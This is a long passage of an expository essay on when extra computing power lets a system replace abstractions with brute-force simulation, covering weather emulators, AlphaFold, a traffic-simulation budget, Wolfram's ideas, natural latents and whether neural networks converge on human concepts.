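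The models did worse on rules from Wolfram's chaotic and complex classes. Simple rules often settle into a fixed state, and a model can then predict correctly by repeating the last state, so the gap may not be due to irreducibility. A fair comparison would leave out the cases where repeating the last state gives the right answer.

In practice, a language model that can run code doesn't have to carry out the steps itself. It can write a short program for rule 30, and an ordinary processor will run a million steps without a mistake. The program still simulates every step by brute force.

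### Weather emulators

Networks have been far more successful at forecasting the weather than at predicting cellular automata. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023) introduced GraphCast, the network that Vonich and Hakim later used. Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained it on 39 years of reconstructed global weather. It takes two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later. By repeating this step 40 times, it produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip. GraphCast beat the main physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on about 90% of 1,380 measures of different variables, heights and times ahead.

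ECMWF has run its own network, AIFS, alongside its physics model since February 2025. At the launch, ECMWF said AIFS was up to 20% better on some measures and used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast.

These emulators pass the check on computation, at least once training is over. They still step through time, but each step covers six hours, compared with a few minutes for a global physics model. GraphCast therefore needs 40 serial steps where a physics model needs well over a thousand. It works like a coarse law fitted to data, with a long time step and no fine detail. It also depends on physics models, which helped produce both its training data and the starting states for its forecasts.

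The results for unusual starting states are worse. *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) tested Pangu-Weather, a network from Huawei. When the differences between starting states were about as large as today's measurement errors, they grew much as they do in physics models. Very small differences should grow rapidly at first, but in the network they did not. If the network were right, perfect measurements would allow forecasts of unlimited length, contrary to Lorenz's argument.

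Record-breaking weather is another difficulty, because by definition the training data contain nothing as extreme in the same place. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared several networks, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, with ECMWF's physics model. The physics model had smaller errors for record heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast lengths. The networks predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be.

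Weather emulators therefore have a shortcut for forecasting temperature, wind and pressure on a fairly coarse grid, in conditions like those of recent decades. We can't learn from them how the smallest errors grow. The physics model is still worth running to study the limits of prediction or to prepare for unprecedented heat.

### Protein structure prediction

AlphaFold 2, also from Google DeepMind, uses a protein's amino acid sequence to predict where its atoms will be once it has folded. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) reports a blind test of AlphaFold 2 on structures that had not yet been published. The median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. A typical prediction takes minutes, while simulating a millisecond of folding takes about 400 billion serial steps.

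AlphaFold relies on evidence that a folding simulation never uses, including known structures and the sequences of related proteins in other species, so it isn't answering the simulation's question with less work. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes together with a mutation in the other. The network learned to use these paired mutations to infer which parts of the protein end up close together. This is a legitimate shortcut to the final structure, but it may not work as well for a protein with few known relatives.

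AlphaFold also gives little information about how a protein reaches its folded structure. Outeiral, Nissley and Deane tested this in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (2022). They treated the intermediate structures generated by AlphaFold 2 and seven other programs as folding paths and compared them with experiments. The paths contained some information about real folding, but they predicted it less well than a trivial method based on features such as the protein's length. They also didn't match the measured folding speeds. AlphaFold's intermediate structures are therefore steps in its own calculation, not a hidden simulation of folding. Molecular dynamics and experiments remain better sources for the folding path and how long folding takes.

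### What unlimited data cannot guarantee

Running rule 30 requires no data because the rule is known, but a network that learns from observations first has to learn how the system behaves. Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko (2024) prove in *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* that for some kinds of system no method is guaranteed to succeed at this. The work has since appeared in Nature Communications, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists reveal limits of AI*. The theorem is narrower than that article's claim that some problems "cannot be solved by AI at all".

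The Koopman operator describes how measurements of a system change from one step to the next. A measurement is called an eigenfunction if every step multiplies it by the same number λ. After n steps it has been multiplied by λⁿ, which provides a shortcut, since its later value can be computed without simulating the steps between. If a quantity x halves at every step, for example, x is an eigenfunction with λ = 1/2, and x² is one with λ = 1/4. Dividing x by 2¹⁰⁰ gives its value after 100 steps. Approximate eigenfunctions allow the same shortcut for a limited time, because an error of ε per step can grow to about nε after n steps.

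The λ values that work, at least approximately, form part of the operator's spectrum. Colbrook and colleagues prove that for some broad classes of systems, no algorithm converges to this part of the spectrum for every system in the class, however much data it receives. One such class contains all continuous, reversible motions of a disc that preserve area. The proof constructs systems that fit the data an algorithm has collected but are altered to make it fail, much as the proof of the time hierarchy theorem constructs a program to defeat a given predictor. Algorithms that make random choices can't guarantee more than a 50% chance of converging.

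That 50% is the chance of convergence across a whole class of systems, not forecast accuracy. The theorem doesn't identify any single system that nobody can learn, and it doesn't rule out algorithms designed for a particular known system. It also stops applying when we know more about the system. Colbrook and colleagues give an algorithm that converges, with error bounds, if the system preserves volume and we know a limit on how far a single step can separate two nearby states. If only one of these conditions holds, an algorithm can still find the spectrum by increasing different kinds of data in a fixed order, for instance by collecting unlimited observations of a few measurements before adding more measurements.

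They also applied their methods to monthly satellite records of Arctic sea ice from 1979 to 2021. The task was to predict, up to six months ahead, whether each square of a map would be open water, meaning less than 15% ice. For forecasts more than one month ahead, their method was more accurate than IceNet, a deep network, and SEAS5, a physics model from ECMWF. IceNet has 44 million parameters and took more than a day to train, while the new method has at most 260,100 and trained on a laptop in under a second.

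The method is a computational shortcut because it predicts a later month by raising λ to a power, without computing the weather in between. It found 17 reliable patterns, including the average ice cover, the yearly cycle and a slow decline. It can therefore answer coarse questions about monthly ice, but it can't predict where a particular floe will drift. Its accuracy also depends on these patterns continuing, and the records it learned from can't show how it would perform if the Arctic began to behave in a way not seen since 1979.

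## Judging whether more compute would make a system drop its abstractions

The sea-ice method needs little computation because it doesn't track individual floes. A system with vastly more compute could track every floe and might then not need monthly averages. Whether it would keep them depends on why systems use abstractions.

### The case for simulating everything

One explanation is that abstractions only make up for limited capacity. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that a system able to model every detail perfectly could manage without them, and that humans need them partly because brains are finite and run on limited energy. Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), gives a similar reason: computers can often go through all the steps of a process, while brains can't. The argument for dropping abstractions then has three steps:

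1. An abstraction discards detail, and a system accepts the loss because it lacks the capacity to keep everything.
2. If a process has no shortcut, the discarded detail can affect what happens later, so a coarse prediction will sometimes be wrong.
3. A system with enough compute therefore has a reason to model the parts directly.

A simulation is also more flexible than an abstraction. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* points out that the best lossless compression of data doesn't depend on one's goals, but the best lossy compression does. Someone whose goals change may therefore need a new abstraction, while a complete simulation can answer questions its builders didn't have in mind.

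Few people predict that more compute will make a system drop its abstractions. *Abstractions are not Natural* uses the point about capacity mainly to argue that different systems will form different abstractions. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report on how to make a trained model reveal what it knows, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that thinks of the world as "atoms and the void". They find the picture useful but don't think it very likely.

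More compute is unlikely to make a system drop its abstractions for everyday objects, because simulating every molecule would take too much storage. Recording the position and velocity of every molecule in a litre of air, at eight bytes per number, takes about 1.2 trillion terabytes. Brute-force simulation could more plausibly replace abstractions for processes with fewer parts, such as the cars in a city or the cells of an automaton.

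The first two steps also have exceptions. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes a game on a grid of 36 black and white pixels. A program moves a cursor, can flip the pixel under it, and scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. One perfect program has separate instructions for each of the 36 pixels. A shorter one uses two categories, "top half" and "bottom half". The post concludes that only a pressure to keep programs short would favour the shorter program.

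But the longer program already contains an abstraction, because at each move it looks at one pixel and ignores the other 35. A program that used all 36 pixels would need an entry for every combination of colours and cursor position, or about 2.5 trillion entries. It would play no better, since the other 35 pixels don't affect whether to flip this one. Extra compute gives a system no reason to restore detail that doesn't affect the result. Similarly, the all-black blocks of rule 146 follow rule 128 exactly, however random the pattern around them looks.

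A system can also keep more detail without keeping all of it. Another commenter under *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* notes that someone who already has the ideal gas law could probably predict a little better by checking for wind currents in the box. The returns from added detail diminish but don't have to reach zero. A system with more compute would therefore probably adopt finer abstractions, such as the temperature and wind at a thousand points, long before it could track every molecule.

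### Coarse questions need coarse answers

The main example in *Eliciting latent knowledge* is an AI that guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. The owner wants to know whether the diamond is still there. The AI's model of the world might record what is at every point in space. Another program would then have to find the diamond among those points and translate its coordinates into "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack".

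An appendix makes this exact with the Game of Life. The people in its example describe their world in terms of objects such as gliders. If a glider is at (4, 10) at step 30, it will be at (5, 11) at step 34. Anyone who knows how gliders move can predict this by adding one to each coordinate. A simulator can do without this law of motion by updating every cell four times and then searching the grid for a glider, but it still needs a definition of which sixteen arrangements of cells count as one.

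Christiano and colleagues point out that the translation may become more complicated with more levels between the model and the question. To count the people in a room, the translation from a model of physical fields might have to go through atoms, molecules and solid objects. If the model had 10¹³ parts, almost any question might involve looking at many of them. Defining what to look for is much harder than doing the computation. A run of a million steps already updates the parts 10¹⁹ times, so looking at each one once more adds only a millionth to the work. But nobody can list the arrangements of atoms that make up a person, whereas sixteen arrangements are enough to define a glider.

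A system that answers coarse questions must keep some coarse labels, but it doesn't have to reason with coarse laws. It can still make its predictions by modelling the parts, and use the definitions of those labels only at the end. Missing information and the number of runs that a decision requires are stronger reasons to keep coarse laws.

### When the starting state is unknown

In the Game of Life example, people can see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 × 1,000 block. The predictor considers every possible history of the grid, discards those that conflict with the counts, and adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain the object. No computer could do this, because if a single block has 300,000 live cells, about 10^265,000 arrangements fit that count. A real simulator would have to draw a sample of starting states, run each one and average the results.

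To sample starting states, a simulator needs to know which ones are plausible, and people usually specify this in coarse terms, such as "air at 20 °C and normal pressure". *Synthesizing standalone world models part 4* raises the more speculative possibility that the most compact description of a system's smallest parts might itself use higher-level abstractions. For example, "a wooden table by the window" narrows down the positions of many atoms in a few words.

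Extra simulation runs may add no information. Under rule 90, a cell's colour after 1,023 steps is the sum, modulo 2, of the starting colours of 1,024 cells. Suppose a forecaster has measured all but one of these cells, and the last is equally likely to be black or white. Simulating both possibilities gives one black result and one white, so the forecaster still can't predict the colour better than a coin toss would.

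Rule 90 is an extreme case because each of those cells matters equally. In city traffic, the exact position of one car usually makes little difference, so an average over many simulated mornings can be informative. We can then work out how many mornings are worth simulating.

### A worked budget

Suppose a city is choosing among 20 timing plans for its traffic lights and wants the lowest average delay on weekday mornings. It has two models, for which I have invented the figures:

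- The detailed simulation follows every car and takes 10 processor-hours per run. Nobody knows where every car will be on a future morning, so the result of one run typically differs from the plan's true average by 10 minutes.
- The coarse model follows only the density of cars on each road and takes one second per plan. Its estimate is typically wrong by 1 minute, by an amount that varies from plan to plan.

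Averaging n runs reduces the simulation's typical error to 10/√n minutes. With 20 plans, this costs 10 × 20 × n = 200n processor-hours:

| Budget in processor-hours | Runs per plan | Typical error of the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 | 3.2 minutes |
| 20,000 | 100 | 1.0 minute |
| 200,000 | 1,000 | 0.3 minutes |

The coarse model achieves an error of 1 minute with 20 seconds of computing. The choice therefore flips at 20,000 processor-hours. Below that budget, the simulation gives worse estimates in spite of all its detail, and above it the simulation is more accurate. In general,

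budget at the flip = cost per run × number of options × (scatter between runs / error of the coarse model)².

This assumes that the simulation's rules are perfect. If they misrepresent how people drive, and this alone causes an error of half a minute, the choice flips at 134 runs per plan, or 26,800 processor-hours. If that error is a minute or more, the choice never flips, because no number of runs can correct a wrong rule. However, the city can compare plans with fewer runs if it tests them all on the same simulated mornings, since a bad morning is likely to raise the delay under every plan.

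The coarse model is still useful when the budget is well past the flip. A morning that is bad in one model is usually bad in the other, so the difference between their results on the same morning might scatter by only 2 minutes. The city can average the coarse model over 250,000 simulated mornings per plan, which takes about 1,400 processor-hours in total. It spends the rest of a 200,000-hour budget on detailed runs, which it uses only to estimate the average difference between the models and correct the coarse result. In that case, the typical error falls to about 0.07 minutes, compared with 0.3 for the detailed simulation alone. Matching this without the coarse model would take more than 20 times as much compute.

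Even when a system has enough compute for simulation to beat its coarse model, it has no reason to discard the coarse model if the two agree reasonably well on individual cases. This is the most serious problem for the argument that compute replaces abstraction.

### Spending compute on better shortcuts

A system can also use extra compute to look for a better coarse model. Because the error is squared in the formula, halving the coarse model's error from 1 minute to 30 seconds moves the flip from 20,000 processor-hours to 80,000. If the city could do this with 20,000 hours of searching, the search would help more than the same number of hours of simulation. A system with growing compute might never reach the flip, because its coarse models would keep improving too.

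In two of Wolfram's projects, brute-force computation produced a more compact description. In an example he gives from 1987, his team spent months of computer time fitting approximate formulas for mathematical special functions, so that their software could evaluate the functions over very broad ranges of inputs without repeating the long calculations. In 2000, he searched systematically through possible axiom systems for logic and found a single axiom with six operations, while the simplest system known before had nine.

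A search for a shortcut can also fail, as every search for a formula for rule 30's centre column has so far. Even a shortcut found after decades may be too slow to use, as the new 3-SAT algorithms show. Running the process at least guarantees progress. Searching therefore makes the most sense when a question will come up many times and there is some sign of regularity, such as a conserved quantity or a pattern that recurs in the runs.

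### Predicting, choosing and communicating

More compute can remove the need for coarse laws in prediction if the starting state is known, the detailed rules are correct and there is time to finish the run. Predicting the millionth row of rule 30 meets all three conditions. Coarse laws remain useful when any of these conditions fails, as in a climate simulation that covers decades of weather.

Choosing is harder because the number of options can grow exponentially. The city had only 20 plans, but choosing separately among four settings at each of ten junctions would give it 4¹⁰, or about a million. Running the detailed simulation 100 times for each plan would take about a billion processor-hours, and ten times as much compute would let it cover only 1.7 more junctions. The coarse model could assess all the plans in about 290 processor-hours, and the city could then spend 20,000 simulating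 the 20 it ranked highest in detail. The coarse model might discard the best plan, but the city could simulate a few rejected plans to check.

The SmartVault has the same difficulty, because its AI searches over many sequences of actions and needs a prediction for each. Christiano and colleagues say that, for simplicity, one can imagine the AI searching by brute force, but that a more interesting system might train a value function, which estimates how good a situation is. A value function is also an abstraction. It reduces everything that might follow from a situation to one number, so the planner doesn't have to simulate every branch to the end. More compute would let the planner simulate more action sequences in full, but it would seldom remove the need to narrow them down first.

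Communication depends more on the receiver than on the sender's compute. Wolfram explains that the detailed activity in one brain differs from that in another, so people package parts of it as concepts that others can unpack. He thinks a single brain needs the same packaging to preserve a thought, because its own activity keeps changing. Two identical copies of a program could skip this step and exchange their internal states directly, but the states might be too large to send. At a trillion bits a second, sending the full state of a litre of air would take about 300,000 years.

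More compute helps when a message is itself a program. "Rule 30 from one black cell, row 1,000,000" specifies the colours of two million cells in a few words, and a computer can recover them with about a trillion updates. Wolfram considers such messages but rules them out for brains, because a brain would have to run the program to find out what the message meant. Computers could exchange them whenever the starting state can be described briefly, but a person would still need a summary, however much compute the sender had.

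### Wolfram's claim about bigger brains

Wolfram thinks a brain with many more than our 100 billion neurons would hold more pockets of reducibility rather than do without them. Human languages have about 30,000 common words, but he says neural networks can easily contain millions of "emergent concepts", most of them unnamed. A bigger brain might have words for more of these and could use one word where we need a phrase, which would make communication faster but more rigid. He expects the network of pockets to become irreducible too, so no finite brain could find them all.

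Wolfram's reasons differ in strength. He begins with brains, which reduce the input from a few million sensors to a small stream of decisions. He calls systems that work this way "brain-like" and regards anything else as computation in general. But a system can produce a small output without using abstractions. For example, a planner could take in millions of sensor readings, run a thousand brute-force simulations and issue one command. If Wolfram doesn't count this planner as brain-like because it simulates, his claim is true by definition and can't be used to predict what powerful systems will do.

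Wolfram also points to the limits of brains, such as a working memory that holds perhaps five to seven items, which help explain why people can't run code in their heads. This is correct, but it supports the other side, because if limited capacity forces people to use abstractions, more capacity should reduce the need for them. Wolfram accepts that people and language models can use a computer to carry out irreducible computations, but he answers that they would still extract only certain features from the results. As with the glider, this shows that they need coarse labels, not coarse laws.

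According to Wolfram, an irreducible process must have infinitely many pockets of reducibility, so a bigger brain would always have more to find. It would benefit only if it kept finding pockets relevant to its decisions, and infinitely many pockets can be irrelevant. In rule 30, for example, the cells beyond the edges of the pattern are white, so infinitely many questions about them have quick answers but no practical value. Wolfram says that we have no way to know how many concepts would be useful.

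The neural networks Wolfram cites are weak evidence for a similar reason. A network with a fixed number of layers can't carry out a long simulation in one pass, so it has to rely on regularities it has learned. Its concepts therefore don't show what a system that could easily run simulations would do. He also asks whether such concepts are useful abstractions or only "incidental examples of compression".

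One of Wolfram's examples suggests that extra computing power can take over detail without making abstractions less useful. People learned to fly helicopters but could not control quadcopters, which have four rotors, until digital controllers took over most of the rotor control. Wolfram expects that a bigger brain could handle more of this detail directly, but engineers divided the task instead. The controller adjusts the rotors many times a second, while the pilot still thinks in terms of up, down, left and right.

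Wolfram's conclusion is convincing for a system that must act quickly on a single pass through its network. If a system has time to run simulations, the traffic budget is a better argument than his, because it shows how a coarse model can make each simulation more valuable. I expect such a system to simulate much more than people do but keep many of its abstractions, using them to choose what to simulate and to correct for having only a limited number of runs.

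### Conditions that favour each approach

| Condition | What wins | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state is exact, the rules are known, and nobody has found a shortcut | Simulation | A coarse model would lose detail that the answer depends on |
| The starting state is uncertain, but the budget is past the flip and no coarse model tracks individual runs well | Simulation | Averaging enough runs gives a smaller error than the coarse model |
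| A coarse law is exact for the question asked | Abstraction | Extra detail costs more and cannot improve the answer |
| The missing measurements matter as much as the known ones | Abstraction | Sampled runs only reproduce the average |
| The answer is needed before a run could finish | Abstraction | More processors cannot remove the serial steps |
| The detailed rules are less accurate than the coarse model | Abstraction | More runs cannot correct a wrong rule |
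| There are too many options to simulate them all | Mixed | The coarse model makes a shortlist and the simulation tests it |
| The coarse model is imperfect but tracks individual runs well | Mixed | Detailed runs estimate a correction to the coarse result |
| The same kind of question will come up many times | Mixed | Simulations provide data for finding a better coarse model |
| People have to understand or act on the result | Mixed | The system can simulate in detail but must report in coarse terms |

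## Judging whether the concepts a system keeps would be ones humans also use

A system with good reasons to keep abstractions may still keep different ones from ours. The city's traffic program might group roads by how their queues respond to a change of signal, a category drivers have no word for. Engineers would then find its advice harder to check. How likely this is depends on how far the process itself determines which abstractions work.

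### The case for overlap

Whether a shortcut works depends on the process, not on who uses it. The formula for rule 90 and the conservation of cars in rule 184, for example, hold for any observer. This is a reason to expect two systems with limited compute to end up with the same shortcuts if they need to predict the same things. The Busy Beaver rules that Gemini found mostly agreed with the human ones, although shared notation may explain the agreement.

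John Wentworth, an independent researcher, turned this idea into the natural abstraction hypothesis in 2021. It combines three claims:

1. For most physical systems, the information that is still relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system.
2. These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
3. Many different kinds of mind or learning program find roughly the same summaries.

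"Far away" can mean distant in space or time, or separated by many intermediate causes. In a sealed box of gas, collisions soon scramble information about where each molecule started. The number of molecules and their total energy stay the same, and together with the volume they determine the temperature and pressure. Little else about the gas's initial state helps predict its state an hour later.

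The first claim is about our physical world and is false for some other processes. Under rule 90, a cell's colour after 1,024 steps depends on two starting cells, 1,024 places to its left and right. Each cell in a starting block therefore affects different distant cells, which can't all be predicted from a small summary of the block.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and David Lorell later gave conditions under which two learners' concepts must match. Their 2025 paper, *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies*, considers two learners who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

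- Mediation: once we know the latent, the separate parts of the data tell us nothing more about each other.
- Redundancy: each part is enough on its own to work out the latent.

For example, the unknown bias of a coin comes close to meeting both conditions. Suppose we toss the coin 20,000 times and divide the record into two halves. If we know the bias, the first half doesn't help us predict the second. We can also estimate the bias to within about one percentage point from either half alone.

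The exact version of the main result has a short proof. Call the two parts X and Y. Suppose one learner has a latent L that can be computed from X alone and from Y alone, and the other has a latent M that mediates between X and Y. Given M, X and Y are independent, so anything computed from X is independent of anything computed from Y. Since L can be computed from either, it must be independent of itself given M. This is possible only if L has a single value once M is known, so M determines L. If both learners' latents are natural, each determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions that tolerate small errors, which matters because real data rarely meet the conditions exactly.

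The guarantee does not hold without redundancy. Suppose two coins, X and Y, land the same way three times out of four. One learner can use X as its latent and another can use Y. Both choices satisfy mediation and both learners make the same predictions, but neither latent determines the other.

The theorem also requires the learners to already agree in their predictions about the same observations, divided into the same parts, so it doesn't cover a person and a machine with different sensors. It doesn't account for computing time either. One latent may in principle determine another even though nobody can compute the second from the first, just as the modulus in Rivest's puzzle determined its two prime factors but didn't help solvers find them. Wentworth's second claim, that human words refer to natural latents, doesn't follow from the theorem and has to be checked concept by concept.

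### Infinitely many pockets

Wolfram's main reason to expect a system's concepts to be different from ours is that there may be too many shortcuts for any two systems to choose the same ones. Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, says that every irreducible process must contain infinitely many pockets of reducibility. His example of a pocket is that the leftmost cell of some pattern is always black. He concludes that there will always be more to invent and discover.

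He treats the claim as a basic consequence of irreducibility and doesn't derive it there. The most natural way to fill the gap is an argument by contradiction:

1. Suppose that an irreducible process has only finitely many pockets.
2. A finite list could then contain every question about the process that has a quick answer.
3. This list would completely describe where the process is predictable, which would itself be a simple fact about it.
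4. An irreducible process cannot have such a simple complete description, so the list must be infinite.

The fourth step doesn't follow, so this isn't a proof. Knowing that a question has no quick answer doesn't provide the answer. A complete list of the pockets of reducibility would therefore leave every other question as hard as before, which is consistent with the definition of irreducibility.

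The claim is easy to prove if any question counts, since the infinitely many white cells beyond the edges of the rule 30 pattern can each be predicted quickly. More interesting statistics can be just as repetitive. When coin tosses set the starting row of rule 30, every later row is also statistically a row of coin tosses. That one law gives infinitely many forecasts, such as that a run of ten black cells begins at about one place in 1,024 and a run of eleven at about one in 2,048.

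A useful version of the claim would say that there are infinitely many pockets that don't follow from one another. Proving it would require a definition of when two pockets are independent and a process known to be irreducible. Zwirn still had no proven example of such a process in 2023. The positive evidence comes from individual cases, such as the predictable properties that Israeli and Goldenfeld found in automata that Zwirn calls only "apparently" irreducible.

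The case against overlap requires only that there be more useful pockets of reducibility than one system can learn, not infinitely many. This is plausible for something as complicated as the weather or a city. Wolfram himself says it is unclear how significant the remaining pockets would be for things we care about.

### What depends on the observer

Which of these pockets a system selects depends on what it can sense, how much it can process and its goals. Wolfram's *Observer Theory* describes observing as treating many different states as the same. A piston, for example, combines the impacts of countless molecules into one force. An observer that merged every state into one would learn nothing, but there are many ways to merge states between that extreme and full detail.

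Wolfram gives examples of how a different observer would have different concepts. An animal that relied on smell would describe the world by how odours drift and spread, in a space with perhaps several hundred dimensions, compared with three for human colour vision. A creature that mainly sensed moving fluids might have little use even for the idea of an object. A brain running a million times faster than ours would register individual photons. Concepts also depend on purposes. People could invent words for all the detailed patterns of clouds, but they have had no need to.

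Wolfram also doubts that some apparently universal concepts are universal. The Wolfram Institute's *How Inevitable Is the Concept of Numbers?* mentions reports of languages that have words for "one", "a pair" and "many" but none for larger numbers. In his 2002 book, he argues that an advanced intelligence need not find prime numbers significant, partly because very little human technology depends on them. This was a weak reason even then, since widely used encryption already relied on large primes.

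The Wolfram Institute's *What Is Consciousness?* similarly goes too far when it argues that the Second Law of Thermodynamics, under which a gas left alone becomes more disordered, appears only to observers with limited computing power. An observer who followed every molecule wouldn't need the law, but could still calculate the temperature and would find that it evened out across the box. The regularity is therefore a property of the gas, though whether it is worth using depends on the observer.

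This distinction resolves much of the disagreement. Wentworth's argument is strongest when two systems have similar senses and are trying to answer similar questions. Wolfram accepts that it should then be possible to translate between their concepts, as between human languages. When the senses or the questions differ, both systems can be right about the same process but share few concepts.

Some of Wolfram's experiments show how training data take the place of senses. He used autoencoders, networks that compress an image into fewer numbers and then rebuild it from them. One was trained on a few billion ordinary pictures from the web. It compressed a photograph of a cat well but had trouble with complicated cellular automata, which in his account it was reconstructing from features such as eyes and ears. Another, trained on handwritten digits, compressed each 784-pixel image into two numbers.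 When he gave it other kinds of images, it rebuilt them to look like digits.

### Thirty thousand words and millions of features

The gap Wolfram describes between 30,000 common words and millions of mostly unnamed concepts in networks is smaller than it looks, because people combine words. Thirty thousand words make 900 million ordered pairs, and many of the unnamed concepts may be familiar things that take two words to describe, such as "wet gravel".

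The number of concepts in a network also depends on how one counts. In 2024, Anthropic researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break down the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model, into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Their largest version had 34 million features, a number they chose themselves, and about two-thirds never became active in a large sample of text. Larger autoencoders tend to split one broad feature into several narrower ones.

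Even the choice of features is partly arbitrary. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same part of one language model with the same data, changing only the random starting weights. In one case with about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared between runs. A feature found in one run may therefore reflect the autoencoder as much as the model, so it is sensible to look for it in several runs before calling it one of the model's concepts.

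### Do different networks converge?

Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues at MIT made the best-known case for convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They proposed that networks trained on different data and for different tasks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. To test this, they took about a thousand captioned pictures from Wikipedia and gave the pictures to vision networks and the captions to language models. Each network turns an item into a list of numbers, which the researchers used to find the ten items closest to it in that network. They then scored pairs of networks by the share of these neighbours that the two had in common.

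Better language models agreed more with the vision networks, as the hypothesis predicts. But the highest scores were only about 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues asked whether 0.16 meant strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with major differences left to explain.

A 2025 result seemed to favour the stronger reading. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Rishi Jha and colleagues learned to translate between the internal codes of different text networks without any examples of the same text in both codes. The translations scored up to 0.92 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match in direction. This would be impossible if each network arranged texts in its own arbitrary way. However, the networks had all learned from human writing, much of it from similar sources, so they may have picked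 up our way of dividing up the world from that writing.

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) showed that networks can produce identical output while working differently inside, which makes correct output poor evidence of a shared concept. They studied tiny networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers then used ordinary training to make other networks draw the same pictures. In the bred skull network, changing one weight could open or close the mouth. In the trained one, the drawing came from tangled parts with no such meaning.

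Two papers from 2026 questioned the measurements behind the Platonic hypothesis. Fabian Gröger and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making networks larger can raise similarity scores even when the networks share nothing. After they corrected for this, most of the similarity in overall geometry disappeared, though some similarity remained in which items are neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the similarity between vision and language networks also falls substantially when the test uses millions of items. The nearest neighbour of a beagle may be any other dog in a set of a thousand pictures, but in a set of millions it might be another beagle in the same pose, and these closer matches often differ between networks. Better language models had tended to be more similar to vision models, but this trend didn't seem to continue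 in newer ones.

Networks therefore seem to share broad categories more reliably than fine distinctions. Even this agreement could come largely from shared data, since people choose what to photograph and write the captions. People also design the networks, often from the same few building blocks, and keep the designs that do well on human tasks. Wolfram suspects a similar effect in protein prediction, where people judge success by features they find significant, such as the general shape. A harder test would use different architectures and data that nobody had selected for human interest, such as raw readings from chemical sensors.

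### New chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2022) nevertheless used probes to find many human chess concepts in its network, including the balance of material and threats to the king. The values it gave the pieces also moved towards the conventional ones during training. Shared data can't explain this agreement. The rules of chess probably explain most of it, because a queen is worth more than a knight to anyone who wants to win. But McGrath and colleagues could look only for concepts that people had already defined.

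Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for the others in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap* (2025). They proceeded in four steps:

1. They took positions in which AlphaZero's search clearly preferred one line of play to another, and looked for a direction in the network's internal values that was consistently higher along the better line. Each such direction was a candidate concept.
2. They kept a candidate only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions.
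3. They checked for novelty by comparing how well internal patterns from AlphaZero's own games and from human games could reproduce the direction. A new concept should be easier to build from AlphaZero's games.
4. They tested the remaining concepts on four top grandmasters. Each first solved some positions, then saw AlphaZero's preferred moves for them, and finally solved new positions that used the same concepts.

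All four players chose AlphaZero's move more often in the last round than in the first, with gains of 6 to 42 percentage points. Each player solved only 12 or 16 positions per round, so the smallest gain was one extra position. The study had no control group that practised on similar positions without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier positions.

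A controlled version would be feasible but would need more data. It would take about 90 answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 25% to 45% at the 5% significance level, and more if the players differ widely in skill. Until someone runs such a test, the study is encouraging evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts, but it doesn't measure how much they learn.

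The study also can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The second step discarded most candidate concepts because the weaker network failed to learn them. Some of these were probably noise, but others may have been useful concepts that are hard to teach.

### Four possible outcomes

When a system keeps an abstraction, it can relate to human concepts in four ways:

| Outcome | Example | Observation that would identify it |
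|---|---|---|
| The same concept | The balance of material in chess | The system's variable and the human label predict each other, even in unusual cases |
| A finer version of a human concept | The number of cars in each stretch of road, where people distinguish only "jam" and "no jam" | The variable fixes the human label but the label doesn't fix the variable, and the extra detail improves predictions |
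| A new concept that people can learn | Possibly the chess concepts from AlphaZero | No combination of human labels predicts the variable well, but people who study examples do better on new cases than a control group |
| A new concept that people cannot learn | No confirmed case | People who study examples do no better than the control group, but another network learns the concept from the same examples |

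Unusual cases matter because different concepts often apply to the same ordinary cases. A variable in a traffic program might match the human label "jam" on almost every morning but measure only whether the average speed is below 20 km/h. A single slow tractor on an otherwise empty road would reveal the difference, because the average speed would be low without a jam. One should also change the variable inside the system to see whether its predictions change accordingly, as in the test for a hidden simulation.

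Whether a system's concept counts as new or as a finer version of a human one can depend on which human labels it is compared with. Doctors, sailors and chess players have many concepts that other people lack, so comparing a system's variable only with everyday words would make too many concepts look new. The comparison should include the vocabulary of people who work on the problem.

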